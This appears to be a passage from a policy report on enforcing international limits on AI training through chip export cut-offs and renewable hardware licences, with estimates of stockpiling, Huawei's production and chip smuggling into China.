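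Detection may take much longer than 30 days, because locating a site does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Satellites could easily find a site with 75,000 H200s, which would draw about 75 megawatts, and the supplier would know where it had sent the chips. To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors would have to check the work itself, for example by rerunning part of a declared job and comparing the results.

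The decision could also take longer, as it did before the Iran snapback. An AI agreement with firm deadlines should allow a faster decision, but even the fastest procedure would be hard to complete before a 39-day run ends.

The recipient's computing power may also keep growing for a while after deliveries stop. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips can take time to install and bring online. A recipient that got a large shipment just before the finding could still be adding those chips to its data centres months later.

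A snapback is therefore better suited to punishing a long-running breach, such as a programme that needs several generations of increasingly large models. The recipient could finish its first run with chips it already has, but each later run would fall further behind. If the danger comes from a single run, the penalty arrives too late to prevent it and can work only by deterring the government beforehand.

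### Buying ahead of the cut-off

A recipient that plans a breach can prepare by buying more chips than it needs. Sales to China before earlier American controls offer mixed evidence of how much stockpiling might happen.

Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the controls of October 2022, and the United States restricted it a year later. Epoch AI estimates that H800 sales rose from about 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, then fell to 20,000 in the fourth. Chinese companies may have rushed to buy before the deadline, but the rise could also reflect growing demand for AI chips worldwide. Nvidia's sales of the H100 and H200, which it could not legally sell to China, rose by almost the same percentage between the second and third quarters. Sales of the older A800, which came under the same new controls as the H800, rose only 8%.

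H20 sales hint more strongly at hoarding. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 963,000 sold in 2024, including 325,000 in the last quarter. ChinaTalk, which uses the same data, puts total purchases at about 1.5 million by the time the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. That leaves roughly 530,000 for the first months of 2025, about 64% more than in the last quarter of 2024. Growth had been about 20% in each of the previous two quarters. A surge just before a restriction is consistent with hoarding, but demand for running models was also increasing, so the figures do not prove that buyers were hoarding.

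Stockpiling is not especially expensive for a government. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year for the same price. A state that buys its chips a year early therefore gives up about 23% of the compute it could have bought by waiting, or about $430 million on a purchase of 75,000 H200s. A company might find that hard to justify, but a government could reasonably treat it as insurance. The state would also need power, cooling and networking to run the chips in a large cluster. A warehouse of unused chips would be a useful warning sign for inspectors.

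### Delivering in small instalments

A supplier can reduce the stockpile problem by delivering chips gradually. For example, a new recipient with no AI chips might be due to receive 75,000 H200s over a year, in equal monthly shipments of 6,250. The table shows how long a 10^26 FLOP training run would take if the recipient broke the agreement after a given number of months, and how long it would take to train an equally capable model if algorithms had improved at the threefold rate until then.

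| Months of deliveries | H200s received | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 | 468 | 427 |
| 3 | 18,750 | 156 | 119 |
| 6 | 37,500 | 78 | 45 |
| 12 | 75,000 | 39 | 13 |

Instalments work well for the first few months. A recipient that cheated after one shipment would need more than a year for the run and would lose the remaining eleven-twelfths of the chips. But a recipient that waited until the end of the year would have the same 75,000 chips as if they had all arrived on the first day, so the schedule mainly gives a patient violator a reason to wait for the last shipment.

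Delivering chips in instalments would have little effect on a recipient that starts with a large stock or buys in very large quantities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting 3 million H200s from the United States to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If deliveries were spread evenly over the year, 250,000 chips would arrive each month. The first month's chips alone could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

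Even if an agreement supplied chips indefinitely, the recipient's stockpile would grow. At a constant 50,000 chips a year, with 9% of the stockpile failing annually, it would approach about 556,000 chips, or more than eleven years' worth of deliveries. As the stockpile grew, each new shipment would be a smaller part of the total, and the threat to withhold it would be weaker.

To prevent this, the supplier could deliver only enough chips to replace failures. A recipient with 100,000 chips would get 9,000 a year, and its stock would stay the same. But losing those deliveries would reduce its computing power by only 9% in the first year, a mild penalty. To keep its share of a world stock that grows 2.6-fold a year, the recipient would need about 169,000 new chips in the first year. A cut-off at the start of that year would be a severe penalty, leaving it with 91,000 working chips instead of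 260,000. If the recipient waited until the end of the year to leave the agreement, it would keep all 260,000.

The threat to stop deliveries is therefore strongest when they are adding most quickly to the computing power the recipient could misuse. Requiring the recipient to return old chips as new ones arrive would help, because the supplier could continue deliveries while keeping the stock within a limit. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit meant to rule out a particular capability would have to shrink by two-thirds a year. Few governments would agree to give back most of their computing power every year even while they were complying with the agreement. They might more readily accept a stock of normal size whose chips needed regular permission to keep running.

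## Chips that stop working without a renewed licence

A hardware licence is a signed authorisation that lets a chip work at full performance until it expires. If delivered chips needed one, a supplier could apply a snapback penalty to hardware already in the recipient's data centres. The supplier would renew the licences while the recipient kept to the agreement's limits and stop renewing them after a breach. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

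The penalty has to take effect through the licence expiring, because a supplier cannot rely on sending the chip an order to stop. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). If the chip needs a new licence every week to keep running, blocking messages does not help the owner.

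### The renewal cycle

Licences rely on public-key cryptography. The issuer signs each licence with a secret private key. Every chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes this cycle:

1. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner sends the number to the issuer.
2. If the recipient is complying, the issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
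3. The chip checks the licence and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops performing essential operations until it gets another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a power cut erases whatever was left.

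A simpler version, called offline licensing, could run in a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which each licence is a small file that specifies one chip, a licence number and an amount of use. The example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip. The chip permanently records the licence number and then accepts only licences with higher numbers. But it may have room for only tens or hundreds of these records, and weekly licences would need 260 over five years.

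An expired licence could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND that would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, 75,000 H200s would do the work of 750. They would need almost 11 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The 1% setting would therefore severely penalise a state that wanted to compete at the frontier, but it would be too lenient under a strict halt.

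### Computing power left after the last renewal

The recipient can keep computing until its last licence runs out. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 75,000 H200s performs:

75,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

| Time left on the licence | FLOP the cluster can still perform | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.7 × 10^25 | Nearly four training runs the size of GPT-4's |
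| 7 days | 1.8 × 10^25 | About nine-tenths of one such run |
| 1 day | 2.6 × 10^24 | About an eighth of one |
| 9 hours | 10^24 | The cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |

These figures assume that the issuer renewed every licence just before deciding to stop. If it decided at a random point in the licence period, the recipient would have half as much left on average. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) says that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling. This cluster would stay below that ceiling after the last renewal only if licences lasted less than four days.

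The recipient may also have started its forbidden run well before the last renewal. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 39 days on this cluster. To interrupt it, inspectors must notice the run, the issuer must stop renewing, and the last licence must expire within that time. A 30-day licence leaves nine days to notice the run and decide to stop renewing, while a 7-day licence leaves 32.

In the earlier timeline, inspectors notice the run on day 30 and the inspectorate finds a breach on day 51. If the issuer kept renewing until that finding, even a one-day licence would expire after the run had ended. The issuer could instead stop renewing as soon as it received a complaint. If the complaint came on day 30, a 7-day licence would expire by day 37, two days before the run ended. But a recipient that had done nothing wrong could then lose its chips for two weeks while the inspectorate considered the complaint.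 To avoid that, it would need a way to clear itself within the seven days, for example by letting inspectors check what the cluster was doing.

Stopping a run on day 37 would achieve little if the recipient had other chips. About 5% of the work would remain, and the recipient could resume from a saved checkpoint and finish in another month with just 5,000 H100s that needed no licence. The licence is much more useful if it expires in the first week or two, when most of the work remains.

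Petrie's firmware paper also warns that owners could stockpile licences. If a licence covers an amount of work instead of a period of time, an owner can leave some chips idle and save their licences for later. With three spare 30-day licences for each chip, plus the one in use, the cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP after the issuer stopped renewing. Petrie proposes that the issuer grant each chip a new licence only after the chip sends a signed report that it has used its previous one.

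### What each mechanism could enforce

Offline licensing and embedded off-switches both stop a chip from working without a renewed licence, and differ mainly in how well they resist tampering. Location verification and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) let a supplier enforce other conditions.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip's firmware checks a signed licence | Shutting off or slowing particular chips | What the chip is computing |
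| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of circuits across the chip check licences separately | The same, against more determined tampering | What the chip is computing |
| Location verification | Known servers time the chip's replies | Limits on where a chip may operate | A forbidden run at an approved site |
| FlexHEGs | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, monitors its work | Limits on the size or type of a run, as well as licences | The purpose of the work; anything done on other chips |

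In Petrie's off-switch design, each circuit controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to get past most of the circuits on a chip without damaging the parts they control, whereas attackers usually need to succeed only once.

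Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a server. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. A supplier could combine the check with a licence, so that a chip stops working unless the check confirms it is in an approved country. This would help against smuggling but would not detect a recipient that broke the training limit in its own declared data centre.

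A flexHEG could prevent the forbidden run. Its second processor, the guarantee processor, monitors all data entering or leaving the AI chip. It records how much computation went into each intermediate result and sends that record with the result. The processors in a cluster can then add up the computation for a whole training run and stop the run at the agreed limit. The supplier could also require a licence only for large runs, so that a lapse would stop frontier training without interrupting ordinary services.

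Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that the processor cannot detect the purpose of a computation. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. Developers could also disguise one large system as several smaller ones, or take a model's weights off the protected chips and continue training elsewhere.

Licences could also help with chips that go missing. A government could hide chips by claiming to have lost them, and inspectors might be unable to disprove the claim. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest refusing licences for the missing chips. Any hidden chips would then stop working, while a government that had really lost its chips would give up nothing.

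### What exists in 2026

Some of the components are already in shipped products. Nvidia's H100 loads only firmware with a valid signature and can reject older versions. It also has identity keys fused in at manufacture and counters that record its operations. Petrie concluded in 2024 that a firmware update might enable such a chip to support offline licensing within a year. There are also commercial precedents. Intel sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, and Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021.

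None of these features was meant to restrain a government. Ansari notes that the H100's security protects cloud customers from one another but does not protect the chip from physical attack. Engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and ordinary firmware can access them.

Ansari's April 2026 review cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of mechanisms that meter or restrict a chip's work. Developers have built prototypes for a related task, using the security features of current chips to test an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the model's owner.

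Embedded off-switches and flexHEGs are still designs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking funders and research teams, predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated both as plausible but needing research and development, the third of four feasibility levels. Ansari rated only software-based location checks higher, as achievable in the near term.

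Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version of flexHEGs, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. An agreement signed in 2027 would still have to begin without either type of control.

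### Chip-security bills in Congress

American lawmakers are closer to requiring location checks on chips than renewable licences. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from several methods, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

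The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, already lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

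The act is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has backed bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. As of early December 2026, negotiators had not agreed on the final text.

Even if the act passes, it would help the US government find diverted chips but not shut them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, with the licence checked before the chips could connect. This bill would be much closer to what a snapback clause needs.

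### Tampering, stolen keys and older chips

A state that holds the chips can try to disable the licence check. Ansari argues that even a government with specialised laboratories would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is a weakness inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari also doubts that circuits as small as those Petrie proposes would have room for the usual protections against tampering.

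Ansari recommends the nuclear inspectors' standard that tampering should leave evidence they can find later. This discourages tampering by a state that still wants to appear compliant. But a snapback switches off the chips of a state that inspectors have already caught, and such a state may not care what evidence it leaves. The chips would have to withstand open attack for months or years, and the state's engineers could practise on as many as they liked. Petrie's off-switch paper treats this as the "ambitious" case, and the main adversary it considers is a secret, well-funded private group.

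Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could sign as many licences as they wanted. The damage would be hard to repair, because Petrie's design builds the public key permanently into the chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the private key, no chip could renew its licence again. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing backups in several places. The chips could also include circuits that use other algorithms, or no cryptography at all, in case someone finds a way to forge signatures.

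Chips made before the feature existed are a more basic problem. Their owners would have to install the new firmware, and a government considering a breach would have good reason not to. A supplier could make the update a condition of future purchases, but the licensing system would still not cover chips from other manufacturers.

The value of licensing depends on how much unlicensed computing power the recipient already has. If a state with 5,000 unlicensed H100s received 75,000 licensed H200s, letting the licences lapse would shut off 94% of its computing power. If China, which has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, received the same shipment, a lapse would shut off only 4%.

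A compliant recipient's chips will also stop if the connection fails or a clerk at the issuer enters the wrong number. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore the connection or deliver licences by satellite or on a storage device. Renewing a 7-day licence every day would give the operator at least six days to deal with a fault. But it would also give a violator at least six days of computing after the last renewal, which weakens the penalty.

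### The fear of a foreign kill switch

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

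Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, but the proposal alone had cast suspicion on a chip already on sale. An agreement that openly required hardware licences would confirm the regulator's fears.

The objection is serious. If a supplier wrongly restores ordinary export controls, the recipient loses future deliveries but has months or years to adapt. If the supplier wrongly withholds licences, the chips that run hospitals, banks and government offices could stop within a week. The recipient has paid for the hardware but still depends on the supplier to keep it running. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of member states and has no power to switch off their reactors. Ansari considers remote disablement technically possible after more research, but rates its political feasibility as speculative, the lowest level.

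A government may still prefer licensed chips to none. In the firmware paper, Petrie expects manufacturers to favour licensing too, since it might let them sell to customers that export controls now exclude. Licensing is easier to accept if some uses can continue even when a licence isn't renewed. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose fallback rules that would always permit small clusters or specific approved workloads, such as running a model that authorities had judged safe. A hospital's system would then keep running during a dispute. But the supplier could not easily force owners to update the fallback rules, so any loophole could be permanent.

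Recipients would also worry about a second, hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest using published designs or developing the security components jointly, then taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10% chance if there were 100.

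### Sharing control of the keys

The main proposed answer to the kill-switch objection is to divide the power to issue licences among several governments. Whether a violator could then block the penalty depends on how many of them must sign a renewal. Suppose five states each hold a key, including the state whose chips need the licence:

| Signatures needed | What a violator needs to keep its chips running | Who could shut off a state that complied |
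|---|---|---|
| Any one | Only its own signature | Nobody else |
| Any three | Its own and two others | Three of the other four |
| All five | Every other state's agreement | Any one of the others |
| Three of the other four | Three states' agreement | Two of the other four |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough to renew a licence, so chips would stop working only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects a complying state very well, but a violator in the group could renew its own licences indefinitely. The penalty would work only against states that had neither a signing key nor an ally with one.

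If every state has to sign licence renewals, the system resembles the Iran snapback, in which one veto was enough to restore the sanctions. A violator could not prevent its own chips from being shut down, but any key-holder could threaten to shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case in which a state secretly finds a way around the licence check on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, and its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

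If there are enough independent states, requiring only some of their signatures avoids both extremes. Excluding the accused state's key stops it from helping to decide its own case. This arrangement would suit a coalition that supplied chips to many smaller countries, and those countries could choose one or two of the key-holders.

Renewable chip licences would not work as a snapback penalty in an agreement controlled by the United States and China alone, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues. If each government holds a signing key and either signature is enough, each can renew its own licences and avoid the penalty. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's chips. That would make the penalty real for both, but it would also require Washington to let Beijing switch off American data centres. Congress would probably find this as hard to accept as China's regulator found the idea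 of a kill switch in the H20.

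## Domestic chips, smuggling and refusal to buy

A supplier can withhold only its own chips, so the strength of the penalty also depends on what the recipient can get elsewhere. China can buy chips from Huawei and from smugglers, and in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the American chips that Washington had approved. Few other importers have a chip industry of their own to rely on.

### Huawei's output

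Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's chips are slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range.

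Epoch AI bases the estimate on Huawei's memory supply because it thinks a shortage of HBM limits how many chips Huawei can finish. It calculates how many chips each source of memory could equip and adds them up. The last column below converts the chips at their peak speeds, which gives a total of about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own total.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
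|---|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | About 330,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile behind much of it to run out in 2026. The slower memory is only a partial substitute, because it is better suited to processing a user's prompt than to writing the answer, which depends more on fast memory.

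### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make in 2027 and 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. It uses outside estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more. It also allows for faulty memory and a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

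In 2026 the gap comes mostly from Huawei's shortage of memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which together make a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving a gap of about 100 times. Huawei's slower chips would then limit it almost as much as its memory shortage. Faster chips are hard to make without EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own before 2030.

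The only estimate for 2030 is a rough one. If China increased its HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still only 12% to 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Smuggled memory could make the forecast too low, but only in very large quantities. Smuggled memory equal to ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei also plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's first stacked chips.

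Huawei's software is harder to forecast. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. But export controls push more developers to try Ascend, and each one finds faults that Huawei can fix. If Huawei's software improved quickly, its chips would do more useful work than a forecast based on peak speeds implies.

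The comparison with Nvidia matters for competition, but much less for a single forbidden training run. About 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 27 such clusters, or nearly four counting only the chips with Chinese HBM. DeepSeek's failure suggests these chips would run well below 40% utilisation, or that the run might not finish. A government that could bring together engineers from several Chinese developers would probably have a better chance than DeepSeek did.

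### Chip counts and computing power

Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. This is compatible with Huawei producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because the 41% covers only China and counts every chip equally, regardless of its computing power.

Chinese chips' share of computing power can be higher or lower than their share of the number of chips. Suppose 41 of 100 chips are Chinese and as fast as an Ascend 950. If the other 59 are H200s, the Chinese chips supply about a quarter of the computing power. If the 59 are H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H200's speed, the Chinese chips supply more than two-thirds. Nvidia could not legally sell its faster chips in China for most of 2025, so the 41% figure may understate the Chinese share of that year's new legal computing power.

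A domestic industry's market share also rises when imports fall. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market dropped from 90% before the export controls to 50% by May 2025. Suppose a country makes 100,000 chips and imports 900,000. If its imports fall to 100,000, its own industry's share rises from 10% to 50%, but the country gets only a fifth as many chips.

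China's share of the world's computing power is a more useful guide to the effect of a cut-off. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Smuggled chips

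Smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute by Epoch AI's count. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade.

Indictments and news investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, most of them in two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

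Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. The estimate depends heavily on this detection rate. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25% and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's own median estimate by this method is 530,000.

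Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each one sells. Its ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, this method gives a median of 700,000.

Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 450,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

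Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could have an innocent cause, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a free-trade zone. Epoch AI's total may also already include some of these servers.

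Malaysia has begun to intercept shipments. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that were labeled as ordinary computer parts in the paperwork (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, the seizure stopped about three days' worth. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that chips were still being diverted. Its count is based on six months of government records, and it thinks the count almost certainly understates the volume.

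Restoring export controls would increase demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the United States lifted that restriction.

### China's computing power without legal imports

The earlier projection of China's stock after a cut-off left out domestic and smuggled chips. It started with 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, or 9% of the world's total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute. On that assumption, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the 2026 rate. The table adds these chips to the projection, then adds smuggled chips at the 2025 rate.

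| Chips added in the first year | China's stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 million | 3.2% |
| Domestic | 2.74 million | 5.3% |
| Domestic and smuggled | 3.22 million | 6.2% |

China's share of world compute would still fall by about a third in a year, but its own computing power would grow by almost 80% without any legal imports. The second year would be harder for China if the foreign memory had run out, and better border enforcement would reduce the figure in the last row. Even so, a snapback would slow the growth of China's computing power without reducing what it already has.

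### Beijing's limits on H200 purchases

Washington had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to China by May 2026, but Beijing decides how many may enter. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

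In mid-July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Beijing was licensing imports case by case and making companies keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

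By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese companies clearly wanted them, since sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow.

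These limits weaken a threat to withdraw access. An allowance of 200,000 H200s equals about ten weeks of China's own production at the 2026 rate. If China bought everything Washington had approved, it would lose the equivalent of nearly ten months of domestic production in a cut-off.

The chips in Hong Kong could reach mainland data centres soon after a breach and would increase the stock there by a third. Washington could not enforce a recall without Hong Kong's cooperation, so a supplier should count the chips as delivered.

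People disagree about why Beijing refuses. Fudan University points to two American conditions on H200 sales. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering, and Washington takes a payment from each sale. Fudan argues that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply it regards as unstable. Trump gave a similar explanation in May, saying that the Chinese "want to develop their own".

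In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire instead called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington did then offer better chips, which fits this explanation, but Beijing kept most of those out too, for months, while prices on the mainland tripled. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but its refusal is expensive and seems less likely to be a bluff the longer it lasts.

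### Whether sales keep China dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales in July 2025 as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* examines the reasoning. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that developers find much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will, and Huawei will lose the income and the users who would help it improve.

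Chinese developers' past choices support this. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024, more than a year after the first American controls on AI chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips but keep their Nvidia chips for training.

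Rhodium Group doubts that more sales would preserve this dependence. Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips to meet their immediate needs, but after three years of changing controls they have learned to prepare for the next change. Huawei has also moved away from American software before. Its HarmonyOS phone system ran Android apps while developers wrote replacements, and in 2024 Huawei launched a version of HarmonyOS that no longer needed Android. Huawei is reportedly working on software that would let CUDA programs run on its Ascend chips.

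Huawei's memory shortage also weakens the case for sales. If Huawei can sell every chip it finishes, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. McGuire argues that China's own chip production falls far short of demand and that the gap will widen. On this evidence, large sales before 2028 would mostly increase China's compute rather than slow Huawei down.

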